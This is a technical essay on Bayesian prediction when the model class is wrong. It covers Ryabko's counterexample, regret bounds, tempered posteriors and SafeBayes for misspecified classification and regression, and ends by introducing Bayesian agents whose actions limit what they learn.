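When the 2 does not appear, these members lose all their weight, but by then another group has departed. The extra loss is 0.585 bits after a 0 and 1.585 bits after a 1, which averages 0.918 bits.

A rule that removed each member as soon as its sequence departed from the data would make the same forecasts as the coin. Bayes' rule removes it one step later, because it weights members only by the probabilities they assigned to past observations. Ryabko argues informally that other ways of combining the members, such as selecting one by description length or weighting them by past performance, fail on the same example. All of these penalize members, and here the members' likelihoods are already too small to allow any penalty. A method that raised the likelihoods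 would succeed here but fail on other classes.

### Mixing the members with uniform guessing

The failure does not require members that give most sequences probability zero. Ryabko notes that the result survives, with a different constant, if we replace each member by an equal average of itself and a uniform guess among the three symbols. This raises the best member's total loss by at most one bit. The mixture becomes an equal average of the old mixture and the uniform guess, so it loses about as much per symbol as the better of the two. The table gives the losses in bits per symbol for three coins.

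| Coin's probability of a 1 | Best member | Mixture of original members | Mixture of altered members | Regret of the altered mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 0.918 | 1.837 | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| 0.49 | 1.000 | 1.999 | 1.585 | 0.585 |

For the coin with bias 1/3, the change reduces regret from 0.918 to 0.667 bits per symbol, so total regret still grows linearly. The change doesn't help for the coin with bias 0.11, because the original mixture already did better than guessing.

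The class is still contrived, because nobody would knowingly collect experts that each stop forecasting sensibly after one departure from a particular infinite sequence. But the example rules out any general theorem that a prior on a class is good enough to compete with its members, and it raises the question of which classes are safe.

### Classes on which a prior is enough

Countable classes are safe by the basic bound. Many uncountable classes are safe because countably many members come close to all the others, provided that we measure closeness on every possible sequence and not only on likely ones. Ryabko uses the distance

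$$d_\infty(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \limsup_{n\to\infty}\, \sup_{x_1 \dots x_n} \frac1n \left| \log_2 \frac{\mu_1(x_1 \dots x_n)}{\mu_2(x_1 \dots x_n)} \right|$$

A class is separable in this distance if it has a countable list of members such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, each member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of something on the list. A mixture over the list then has vanishing average regret against the whole class on any data, because its regret against any member is at most the fixed penalty for a nearby member on the list plus about $\varepsilon n$ bits, with $\varepsilon$ as small as we like.

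The log losses of two coin models with heads probabilities 0.3 and 0.301 differ by at most 0.005 bits per toss on any sequence. Coins with rational biases therefore come close to every coin, and the same argument works for processes with a finite memory of any length. A forecaster who only wants to predict about as well as the best finite-memory model can safely put a prior on these models, even if the real process depends on its whole past. By contrast, any two members of the class in Ryabko's counterexample are infinitely far apart, because each gives probability zero to sequences that the other allows.

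Separability is sufficient but not necessary. Consider the deterministic sequences that have fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros among their first $n$ symbols, for every $n$. Any two are infinitely far apart, but a predictor that assigns probability $1/n$ to a zero at step $n$ has vanishing loss per step on all of them. A prior on the class can also achieve vanishing loss per step. A deterministic member has infinite loss on any data but its own, so competing with these members is the same as predicting the sequences they generate, and the theorem for true members applies.

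Ryabko also considers a weaker goal, which he calls the middle case, where the predictor's loss per step must vanish whenever some member's does. If any predictor achieves this, then a mixture of countably many members achieves it too. The counterexample does not contradict this, because the best member there keeps losing 0.918 bits per symbol, so the weaker goal does not require the predictor to match it. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no bound for a finite number of steps.

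The middle case is easier than achieving vanishing regret, as the following class shows. The class has one member for each binary sequence. That member gives the sequence's next symbol probability 2/3 as long as the data follow the sequence, and forecasts 1/2 after any departure. Always forecasting 1/2 solves the middle case for this class. But no predictor has vanishing regret, because every predictor loses at least one bit per step on some sequence, while the member for that sequence loses only 0.585 bits per step.

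### Stationary processes are too strong as competitors

Any stationary process can be learned when it generates the data, but no predictor has vanishing regret against the class of all stationary processes if the data can come from outside that class.

Ryabko's proof embeds an arbitrary sequence in a stationary process. The process has hidden states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outputs the $j$-th symbol of the chosen sequence in state $j$. From state $j$ it moves to state $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$, and otherwise it returns to state 1. Its output is mostly short beginnings of the chosen sequence, one after another. Because the process is stationary, the probability that it starts in state 1 equals the long-run fraction of time it spends there, about 0.61. From state 1, it gets through the first $n$ states without returning with probability $1/n^2$. As a predictor of the chosen sequence,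 it therefore loses at most $2\log_2 n + 0.72$ bits over $n$ symbols, which is less than 21 bits for 1,000 symbols.

An opponent can construct a sequence on which our predictor loses at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 symbols, while some stationary process loses fewer than 21. Even the middle case therefore has no solution for stationary processes. Anyone who wants to compete with them has to settle for a smaller class, and finite-memory processes are the obvious choice.

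A class may contain a good predictor for each sequence in a set that is too large for any single predictor to handle. Ryabko makes this precise with Hausdorff dimension, which measures the size of a set of infinite sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Any countable set has dimension 0, and the set of all sequences has dimension 1. The set of binary sequences in which one third of the symbols are 1s has dimension 0.918. If a predictor loses at most $\alpha$ bits per step on every sequence in a set of binary sequences, the set has dimension at most $\alpha$. For larger alphabets, the bound is $\alpha$ divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols.

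One predictor can match the best member of the class on every individual sequence if and only if, for every $\alpha$, the sequences on which the best member loses at most $\alpha$ bits per step form a set whose dimension is within the same limit. Here the loss per step is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. Stationary processes fail this criterion at $\alpha = 0$, where the limit is 0 but the set contains every sequence. Ryabko's counterexample meets it, since the typical sequences have dimension 0.579 in an alphabet of three symbols, exactly the limit for a loss of 0.918 bits. So we can use this criterion to determine whether a good predictor exists, but not whether we can get it from a prior on the class. Ryabko asked in 2016 which classes allow that, and separability is only a partial answer.

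### Should we enlarge the class?

Ryabko concludes that we should make the class large enough to contain the true environment, even if the worst-case loss per step then stays above zero. If the class leaves out the true environment, he warns, any combination of its members may be useless.

The advice works on his counterexample. If we add every typical sequence to the class as a deterministic member, the data come from a member, and some prior achieves 0.918 bits per symbol. But adding only the coin, with half the prior weight, works just as well, even though the true sequence is still outside the class. The class therefore needs to contain a good predictor, which does not have to be the true environment.

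The loss from using a larger class can be very small. On 10,000 tosses of the 60% coin, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule loses about 6.2 bits, compared with about 292 for the three-coin mixture.

The bound on the loss rises with the size of the class. If the coin's bias may change about once every 100 tosses, a prior over the times of the changes and the biases between them guarantees a loss of at most about 0.12 bits per toss. About 0.04 of this comes from relearning the bias after each change, and the rest from locating the changes. If the class includes every sequence, the guarantee is no better than that of guessing.

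If we leave half the prior weight on the old class, enlarging the class adds at most one bit to the total log loss on any data. This removes most of the statistical risk, but the larger class still takes more computation and may not improve predictions. If the added part is huge, the true environment may have so little weight that the data run out before it noticeably affects the predictions.

The advice is therefore too strong as a general rule. It applies fully to uncountable classes that fail conditions such as separability. For a class of finite-memory models, the mixture already does about as well as the best member. The reason to enlarge such a class is that its best member may be poor.

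### How far the enlargement has to go

If low regret is the goal, Feder and Polyanskiy show that a very small enlargement is often enough. They assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution $P$, which may lie outside the class. An opponent chooses $P$ at random from a distribution $\pi$, and $c(P)$ denotes the divergence from $P$ to the nearest member. By a heuristic argument, the lowest regret that we can guarantee is then

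$$\sup_{\pi} \left\{ I_n(\pi) - n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(P)] \right\}$$

where $I_n(\pi)$ is the mutual information between $P$ and the data. The opponent gains from a $P$ that is hard to learn, but a $P$ far from the class also makes the best member lose, and regret does not count that loss against us.

A thousand tosses give at most about 4.6 bits of information about a coin's bias, so the opponent can gain only by choosing coins that lie, on average, within 0.0046 bits per toss of the class. The 60% coin makes our total loss large, but it is a poor choice for the opponent against the three-coin class because it lies 0.029 bits per toss from the fair coin.

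Feder and Polyanskiy prove a rigorous version for sets of possible truths whose capacity grows more slowly than $n$. The best guaranteed regret lies between the minimax loss of the class and, up to a vanishing term, the minimax loss of the class enlarged by every possible truth within a small divergence $\varepsilon$. The two bounds often meet as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When they do, we can find a nearly optimal predictor by enlarging the class slightly and then using a standard prior for the realizable case. This guarantees only low regret, so if the best member of the class predicts badly, we need a larger class to reduce the loss itself.

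### Putting the prior on altered experts

We can also leave the competitors as they are and put the prior on something else. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2022) does this for forecasts that use side information. Before each yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster sees features such as today's pressure and humidity. An expert is a function that turns these features into a probability. An opponent may choose both the features and the outcomes, and we measure regret against the expert that does best in hindsight.

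The method first replaces the class with a finite list of substitutes, which Wu and colleagues call a global sequential covering. For any expert and any sequence of features, some substitute must stay within $\alpha$ of the expert's forecast at every step. A substitute may use all the past features and need not belong to the class.

Close forecasts are not enough under log loss. If an expert gives an outcome probability 0.01 and its substitute gives it 0, the substitute has infinite loss when the outcome occurs. The algorithm therefore changes every forecast $g$ to

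$$\tilde g = \frac{g+\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

and forms a Bayesian mixture of the altered substitutes with equal weights. The expert's probability for the observed outcome is at most the substitute's original probability plus $\alpha$. It is therefore at most $1+2\alpha$ times the altered probability, so each step adds at most $\log_2(1+2\alpha)$ bits. If the list has $N_\alpha$ entries, the regret over $T$ steps is at most

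$$T\log_2(1+2\alpha) + \log_2 N_\alpha$$

A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the first term but requires a longer list. Earlier methods changed only the forecasts near 0 and 1, and their bounds had worse constants.

The same idea handles Ryabko's counterexample without approximation. On any data, each member of the class forecasts like the coin for some number of steps and then forecasts only 2s. For $n$ symbols, we can therefore replace the uncountable class with $n$ substitutes from outside it, where the $k$-th forecasts like the coin for $k$ steps and then forecasts only 2s. On any data, one of them makes the same forecasts as the member we are competing with. A mixture of these substitutes has a regret of at most $\log_2 n$, or 10 bits over 1,000 symbols, compared with an average of at least 917 bits for any prior on the members.

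### What the altered prior achieves

In Wu, Heidari and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Log-loss via Bayesian Algorithms*, the longer account of this method, the main application is to experts with $d$ adjustable parameters. Suppose the parameters lie in a ball of radius $R$, and moving them by a distance $r$ changes a forecast by at most $Lr$. With $\alpha = d/T$, the regret is at most

$$d\log_2\!\left(\frac{2RLT}{d}+1\right) + 2.9\,d \text{ bits}$$

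For some classes of this kind, every predictor must have a regret of about $d\log_2 T$ bits, so no predictor can improve the leading term in general. If the logarithm of the forecast probability also has bounded curvature as a function of the parameters, the leading term halves. Logistic regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum of features into a probability, meets this condition. The table applies both bounds to a logistic regression with ten parameters, where the parameters and the features both lie in balls of radius 1.

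| Steps | General bound | Bound using curvature | Curvature bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 bits | 37 bits | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 185 bits | 86 bits | 0.00009 |

The better bound also uses a prior that extends outside the class. Wu and colleagues use a uniform prior over a ball slightly larger than the permitted one. If the best expert's parameters lie on the edge of the permitted ball, a prior that stopped there might give too little weight to parameters near the expert's.

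Regret can grow more slowly than $T$ even when there are more parameters than observations. For one class of linear experts with parameters and features in the unit ball, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The general method is often impractical. With ten parameters and a million steps, the list in the example above may need around $10^{47}$ substitutes. The curvature version avoids the list by using a continuous prior, which is practical if a computer can sample efficiently from the updated weights. Both versions also set their constants using the number of steps, which must be known in advance.

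For some classes, no short list exists. Suppose each expert has a threshold between 0 and 1, and forecasts a 1 with certainty when the feature is below it and a 0 otherwise. If we know all 1,000 features in advance, the best guaranteed regret is about 10 bits. If the features arrive one at a time, it is 1,000 bits, because the opponent can place each new feature in the middle of the thresholds still possible and choose whichever outcome we thought less likely. Some threshold fits all the outcomes, so the best expert loses nothing.

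Finite classes can also benefit from a prior outside the class. Weighting the $|H|$ experts equally guarantees a regret of at most $\log_2 |H|$ bits. Wu and colleagues show that for some finite classes, every prior on the experts has regret of order $\log |H|$, while another predictor has regret of order $\sqrt{\log |H|}$. The regret is bounded either way, unlike in Ryabko's counterexample, but the difference may be substantial when the number of experts is very large.

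### A normal distribution with an unknown mean

The standard predictors can miss the best possible regret even in the most familiar statistical model. Feder and Polyanskiy take the normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean in a bounded region of $d$ dimensions. If one of them is true, the minimax loss over $n$ observations is approximately

$$\frac d2 \log_2 \frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log_2(\text{volume of the region})$$

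For the class of $d$-dimensional Gaussians with identity covariance and unknown mean, the lowest regret a predictor can guarantee is provably the same, up to a vanishing term, whether the data are independent draws from a distribution in the class or from any distribution. If the data can be any sequence and we compare the predictor with the best mean in hindsight, this regret is $0.72\,d$ bits higher. With one dimension, means between −10 and 10, and 1,000 observations, the two values are about 7.3 and 8.0 bits.

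The normalized maximum likelihood predictor (NML) guarantees the higher value on every sequence, but it does not achieve the lower one for independent draws. It falls short even when the data are normal with a variance below 1, and at a variance of 1/2 its regret is 0.36 bits above the optimum. Assuming a variance of $1-1/n$ instead of 1 corrects this for data without heavy tails.

Heavy tails can keep the expected regret of both NML and the Bayesian mixture with the Jeffreys prior, which is uniform over the region here, above the optimum. In Feder and Polyanskiy's example, adapted to the numbers above, each observation is 0 except for a tiny chance of being 20,000 or −20,000, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In nearly every run, all 1,000 observations are 0, and each predictor's regret is 0.72 bits above the optimum. About one run in 400,000 contains an outlier, which moves the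 sample average to 20 or −20. Each predictor then does far better than the member with mean 0, because its estimate moves towards the average. These rare gains would offset the full 0.72 bits if the estimate could reach the average, but it stops at 10 or −10, so they offset only three quarters, and the expected regret stays 0.18 bits above the optimum. The gap does not shrink as $n$ grows, provided that the outliers become larger and rarer in proportion.

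Feder and Polyanskiy's predictor is optimal up to a vanishing term. It puts most of its weight on an NML predictor with a slightly larger region of means and a variance slightly below 1, and the small remainder on a distribution that allows the sample average to lie far outside the region. It also keeps NML's guarantee for arbitrary sequences, again up to a vanishing term.

A prior that stops at the edge of the class can cause a large loss even when the data contain no outliers. Suppose the data are normal with mean 11 and variance 1. With a uniform prior on means from −10 to 10, the regret against the best member of the class after 1,000 observations is about 14 bits, roughly twice the optimum. The best member loses another 721 bits relative to the true distribution, so the total loss is about 736 bits. Extending the prior to cover means from −12 to 12 reduces the total loss to about 7.5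 bits. When the true mean lies well inside the old range, the extension adds only 0.26 bits, which will seldom matter in one dimension.

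## How strongly to weight the prior when the model is wrong

The basic bound limits a mixture's log-loss regret on any data, but low log-loss regret doesn't guarantee a spam filter that makes few errors. If the noise model is wrong, Bayes' rule can keep favouring filters that make far more errors than another filter in the class, however much data arrives.

Suppose we have $m$ independent labelled samples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and a countable class of classifiers, which are rules that give each email one of the two labels. The error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new email. Classifiers output labels rather than the probabilities Bayes' rule requires, so we usually add a noise level $\theta$ and assume that each true label differs from the classifier's output with probability $\theta$, independently of the email. This assumption is rarely true, because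 some emails are harder to classify than others.

### Where a misspecified posterior settles

When the true distribution lies outside the class, the updated weights usually concentrate on the members with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended it to much larger models in 2006. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the strongest of these theorems require considerably stricter conditions than those for a correct model.

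The nearest member in this sense may be a poor basis for decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the class consists of a 45% coin and a 95% coin. Compared with forecasting the true probability, forecasting with the 45% coin loses 0.07 bits per toss and forecasting with the 95% coin loses 0.80, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. The posterior therefore settles on the 45% coin, and the predictor guesses tails, which is wrong 60% of the time. With the 95% coin, it would have guessed heads and been wrong 40% of the time.

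Classifiers with an adjustable noise level avoid this problem. Grünwald and Langford show in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the best noise level for a classifier is its own error $L$. At that level, its log loss is $H(L)$ bits per sample before we subtract the randomness of the labels, where $H(L) = -L\log_2 L - (1-L)\log_2(1-L)$ is the binary entropy. Since $H$ rises with $L$ up to 1/2, the nearest member is also the one with the fewest errors. But the posterior may never concentrate on that member if the class is large.

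One reason is that the posterior settles on the best member more slowly when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a class of two equally weighted coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. If the true coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% coin is the better model, but after 50 tosses there is still a 10% chance that it is not ahead. If the true coin landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be about two in a million. With only two members, the posterior soon recovers, but with infinitely many bad members, some will always have fit the data well so far by chance.

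### A factor for the prior

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out exactly how much damage this luck can do. They study a rule that selects the classifier $h$ with the smallest value of

$$\lambda \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)} + m\,H(L_S(h))$$

among those with a training error $L_S(h)$ of at most 1/2. Here $\pi(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$. The second term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the classifier's mistakes on the samples. With $\lambda = 1$, we get the ordinary Bayesian weighting, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the prior count for more. The same factor appeared in approximate description-length selection, where any fixed $\lambda$ of at least 1 was enough because the truth belonged to the class.

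*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous priors. Its PAC-Bayes rule returns a distribution $Q$ over classifiers and draws one from it for each prediction. The rule chooses $Q$ to minimize $\lambda$ times the divergence of $Q$ from the prior, plus $m\,H(L_S(Q))$, where $L_S(Q)$ is the average training error of a classifier drawn from $Q$.

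Now let $L^*$ be the error of a good competitor whose prior weight does not shrink as the data grow. As $m$ goes to infinity, the error of either rule at $\lambda = 1$ can come arbitrarily close to the following limit, but cannot exceed it:

$$1 - 2^{-H(L^*)}$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, we replace $H(L^*)$ by $H(L^*)/\lambda$. For $\lambda$ above 1, the limit is the solution $q$ below 1/2 of

$$-(\lambda-1)\log_2\!\left(q^{a} + (1-q)^{a}\right) = H(L^*), \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}$$

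| Error of the competitor | $\lambda = 1/2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 48% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% | 27% | 21% |

If $\lambda$ is at least 1, the limit stays below 50%, so the rule still does better than guessing. The damage is worst, relative to the competitor's error, when that error is very small. At $\lambda = 1$, the rule's error is guaranteed only to be at most 5.4% when the competitor's is 1%, and at most 0.8% when the competitor's is 0.1%. These figures are for the worst combination of prior and data source, and on many problems the rule's excess error will be much smaller or absent.

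### How a lucky classifier wins

Zhu and Srebro prove the lower bound by constructing a problem in which a fair coin determines each label. One good classifier disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and infinitely many bad classifiers each disagree 25% of the time. Given the label, the bad classifiers' mistakes are independent of one another. The prior assigns a weight of 1/10 to the good classifier and roughly $1/(i \log^2 i)$ to the $i$-th bad one.

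Each bad classifier has a probability of $0.75^{1000}$, or about $2^{-415}$, of labelling 1,000 samples without a mistake. Since the list is infinite, we can expect one that does so at around place $2^{415}$. The good classifier makes about 100 mistakes.

| | Bits for the prior weight | Bits for the mistakes | Total at $\lambda = 1$ | Total at $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 3 | 469 | 472 | 476 |
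| Lucky bad classifier | 432 | 0 | 432 | 865 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the lucky classifier wins by 40 bits, but it will mislabel a quarter of new samples. As those mistakes accumulate, another classifier much further down the list replaces it. At $\lambda = 2$, the good classifier wins comfortably. A bad classifier that comes earlier in the list and makes some mistakes does better than the bad one in the table, but it still needs about 700 bits.

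In general, a bad classifier with error $L'$ that has made no mistakes is so far down the list that specifying it takes about $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-L'}$ bits per sample, while the good classifier takes $H(L^*)$. The bad one takes fewer bits, and so wins, if $L'$ is below $1 - 2^{-H(L^*)}$, the limit given above. No prior can raise this limit. Its weights sum to 1, so it cannot give enough weight to enough classifiers for one with an error above the limit to make no mistakes by chance.

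The example depends on slowly falling weights, the same kind that limited the damage when the all-zero sequence was missing from the class. With weights proportional to $2^{-i}$, the lucky classifier would need $2^{415}$ bits. Grünwald and Langford show that weights proportional to $1/i^d$ still allow inconsistency, although their bound on the possible error falls as $1/d$. Their argument works at $d = 2$ but fails at $d = 3$ for a competitor with 10% error, and works up to $d = 4$ for one with 1% error. So no fixed power is steep enough to prevent inconsistency for every competitor.

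### Letting λ grow with the sample

Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves some excess error in the worst case. Zhu and Srebro bound the excess over a competitor $h^*$, up to a constant factor that matters only when $L^*$ is close to 1/2, by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} + \lambda\,\frac{\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h^*)} + \log_2 m}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\log^3 m}{m}}$$

The first term is the cost of trusting lucky classifiers, and the second is the cost of ignoring data. They are equal when

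$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{m}{\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h^*)} + \log_2 m}}$$

which is $\sqrt m$ apart from the logarithms. If the competitor has a prior weight of 1/1000, this suggests a $\lambda$ of about 21 for 10,000 samples and 183 for a million. The bound hides constants, so these numbers are a starting point for tuning. For the error to approach $L^*$, it suffices that $\lambda$ grows without limit but more slowly than $m/\log m$.

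If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $m$, the prior can outweigh any amount of data. Suppose there are only two classifiers, a good one with 5% error and prior weight 1/10, and a bad one with 45% error and prior weight 9/10. Ten thousand samples favour the good one by about 7,100 bits. The prior favours the bad one by $3.17\lambda$ bits, which is 67 bits at $\lambda = 21$ but 31,700 bits at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. If we always set $\lambda = m$, we keep choosing the bad classifier however many samples we collect. Zhu and Srebro prove that the limiting error can come arbitrarily close to 50% once $\lambda$ stays above $10m$. The worst case between $m/\log m$ and $10m$ is still unsettled.

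### Why a better prior on the noise level does not help

A Bayesian might prefer to leave Bayes' rule alone and choose a more cautious prior on the noise level. Zhu and colleagues found the prior that would do the job. The PAC-Bayes rule with factor $\lambda$ gives the same posterior as ordinary updating with a noise level estimated from the data, if the prior density on the noise level is proportional to

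$$\left((1-\theta)^\lambda + \theta^\lambda\right)^{-m/\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 2$ and $m = 1000$ samples, this density is $2^{500}$ times as high at a noise level of 1/2 as at zero. With 2,000 samples, the factor is $2^{1000}$. The prior has to become more extreme as the sample grows, so it can't represent anyone's belief about the noise before seeing the data.

A static prior with positive density at every noise level changes each classifier's total by a bounded number of bits, but the lucky classifier's lead grows in proportion to $m$. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such prior gives the same posterior in the limit as a uniform prior, and therefore the same inconsistency.

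Knowing the noise level exactly would help, but not enough. If we fix it at 10%, the good classifier's true error, the rule with $\lambda = 1$ can still select a classifier with an error of up to about 22% in the construction above, down from 28%.

### Which results cover the full posterior

Grünwald and Langford gave the first example of this inconsistency in 2004. They showed that the rule that selects one classifier at $\lambda = 1$ can have an error approaching $H(L^*)/2$ when a competitor has error $L^*$. For a competitor with 10% error, this is 23%. They did not prove an upper limit. Zhu and Srebro later found the exact value, which is 28% for the same competitor.

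Grünwald and Langford also consider classifying by a vote weighted by the full posterior, as a Bayesian normally would. Zhu and Srebro's problem can't serve as the example here, because its bad classifiers make independent mistakes, so a vote among many of them would almost always be right. Grünwald and Langford therefore divide the samples into easy and hard ones. Every bad classifier is right on the easy samples and wrong slightly more than half the time on the hard ones, so voting doesn't remove the errors.

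The upper limit for the vote follows from the basic bound. As with guesses under the universal prior, the number of mistakes cannot exceed the mixture's total loss in bits, which here is at most about $m\,H(L^*)$. Once $L^*$ exceeds 11%, this limit is above $m/2$ mistakes, so it no longer guarantees that the vote does better than random guessing.

| Method at $\lambda = 1$ | Worst-case limiting error against a 10% competitor |
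|---|---|
| Select one classifier | 28% |
| Draw one from the PAC-Bayes posterior | 28% |
| Draw one from the full Bayesian posterior | at least 28% |
| Weighted vote of the full posterior | between 23% and 47% (upper limit averaged over time) |

For the full posterior, which averages over the noise level instead of estimating it, Zhu and colleagues prove only the lower bounds. It is an open question whether a growing $\lambda$ also makes this posterior consistent, so the recommendation of about $\sqrt m$ is proven only for the selection rule and the PAC-Bayes rule.

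In one of Grünwald and Langford's variants, the good classifier is the best possible one for the data, and the model is wrong only in assuming that all samples are equally noisy. For example, 40% of the samples may be hard, and the good classifier may be wrong on a quarter of those and never wrong on the easy ones.

### The same failure in linear regression

Uneven noise also causes problems in linear regression, a much more familiar model. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus normal noise. The Bayesian didn't know which predictors mattered and averaged over 51 linear models, where model $p$ uses the first $p$ of 50 candidate predictors. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

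This was true in one experiment, where the noise variance was 1/40. In the other, a fair coin flip determined whether each observation had all predictors and the outcome equal to zero or had a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the best model in the class still had the correct four coefficients. The zero observations look harmless because they lie exactly on that model's regression line.

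With even noise, ordinary Bayesian averaging did very well. With uneven noise, its expected squared error, averaged over 30 runs, stayed at about three times the optimum until around 100 observations. It favoured models with far too many predictors and overstated its accuracy. With 100 candidate predictors instead of 50, it took much longer to recover, though the extra candidates made no difference when the noise was even. This suggests that it might never recover with unlimited candidates, but Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove it.

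Throughout this period, the mixture's log loss was lower than that of the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The mixture combined complicated models whose average forecast was very confident near zero, where half the observations lay, and somewhat wrong elsewhere. Under log loss, the gain at zero outweighed the loss elsewhere. No single model in the class can make such forecasts, so the mixture can have low log loss without low squared error, even though the two go together for each model separately. Under the Bayesian's own prior, a lead over the best model as large as the mixture's after about 90 observations had a probability below one in ten trillion.

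### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a tempered posterior, which multiplies each member's prior weight by its likelihood raised to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, then normalizes. This power, called the learning rate, corresponds to $1/\lambda$. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayes, and setting $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior weights unchanged.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with a method called SafeBayes, which tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it computes the average log loss on each observation of a single member drawn from the tempered posterior given the earlier observations. It then picks the value with the smallest total. It does not use the mixture's own log loss, because hypercompression makes that loss low exactly when the squared error is high. When they tried choosing $\eta$ that way, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

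SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations with uneven noise as with even noise to reach the same squared error. This is about the best one could expect, since half the observations in the uneven experiment carry almost no information. With even noise, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging. In a version with polynomials and 100 observations, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 2.5. The worst-case theory requires $\lambda$ to grow without limit, but a moderate value may be enough on a given problem.

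Several standard alternatives also failed on the uneven data, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation for choosing the number of predictors. Choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation worked with squared error but failed badly with log loss. I think the most useful practical lesson of the experiments is to tune the learning rate on the loss that matters for the decision.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example. The effect shrinks if the easy observations are close to zero rather than exactly zero, and one standard prior prevented it until the share of easy observations rose. They also say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave like this. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes requires likelihood ratios to have a fixed upper limit, which they lack under normal noise, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so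 far. In the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 version of the paper, they add that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems of misspecification.

### When to keep the ordinary weighting

If the model is correct, Bayes' rule needs no correction. Grünwald and Langford cite a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, by which the posterior on a countable class of classifiers concentrates on the true one if the noise assumption also holds. In their own example, Bayes fails even if the good classifier starts with 99% of the prior weight, so the failure comes from the wrong noise model and not from a low prior weight. Even with a correct model, how long the posterior takes to concentrate depends on the problem. Zhu and Srebro show that if we choose the worst problem separately for each sample size, the limiting error at $\lambda = 1$ is above the competitor's error $L^*$ and at most $2L^*(1-L^*)$, which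 is 18% when $L^*$ is 10%.

Ordinary Bayes keeps its cumulative log loss guarantee even when the model is wrong. In the regression experiments, the best model has six parameters, so the mixture's total log loss can exceed that model's by only about $3\log_2 n$ bits (roughly 20 after 100 observations) plus a constant. For compressing data or betting on it, $\lambda$ should therefore stay at 1, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree.

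Small classes are mostly safe too. A class with finitely many classifiers, or infinitely many that can fit only a limited variety of labellings, eventually runs out of classifiers that fit the data by luck. Classes that contain every mixture of their members also tend to be safe, in the sense that the posterior concentrates on the nearest distribution. But if we add all the mixtures to a class of classifiers, the nearest distribution may make more errors than the best original classifier, which is the same problem as with the 45% coin.

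Tempering slows learning when the model is right. With a learning rate of 1/10, the true 3/4 coin that started with a weight of 1/1000 would need about 530 tosses instead of 53 to reach the same weight as the fair coin.

Before accepting that drawback, we can check whether the posterior behaves as it would if the model were correct, by measuring the gap between the average log loss of a single member drawn from the ordinary posterior and the log loss of the mixture. For countable classes with bounded likelihood ratios, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a Bayesian should expect the gap per observation to shrink about as fast as $(\log n)/n$. If the gap stays large, the mixture's low log loss comes from combining members that predict badly on their own, and a smaller learning rate is then most likely to reduce errors.

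## When the agent's actions decide what it learns

A spam filter with a bad prior still receives the correct label for every email in its sample, so it keeps getting evidence against the prior. An agent gets no such evidence about an action it never tries. If its prior wrongly treats the action as worthless, it may never try the action and so never correct the mistake.

### What the basic bound guarantees an agent

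At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment now assigns each percept a probability that depends on the agent's actions, and the Bayesian mixture averages these probabilities as before.

The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards. The weights come from a discount function, which usually makes later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the next 100 rewards make up 63% of the value. A Bayesian agent estimates the value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ by averaging over environments:

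$$V^\pi_\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\, V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

where $w_\nu(h)$ is the updated weight of $\nu$. It then follows the policy with the highest estimate.

The basic bound still applies to the percepts the agent receives. Under any policy, the total log loss of its forecasts is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits more than that of the true environment $\mu$. Its estimate of its own policy's value therefore converges to the true value. But if two environments assign the same probabilities to everything that happens under this policy and differ only in what would follow some other action, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, so their ratio never changes from its prior value.

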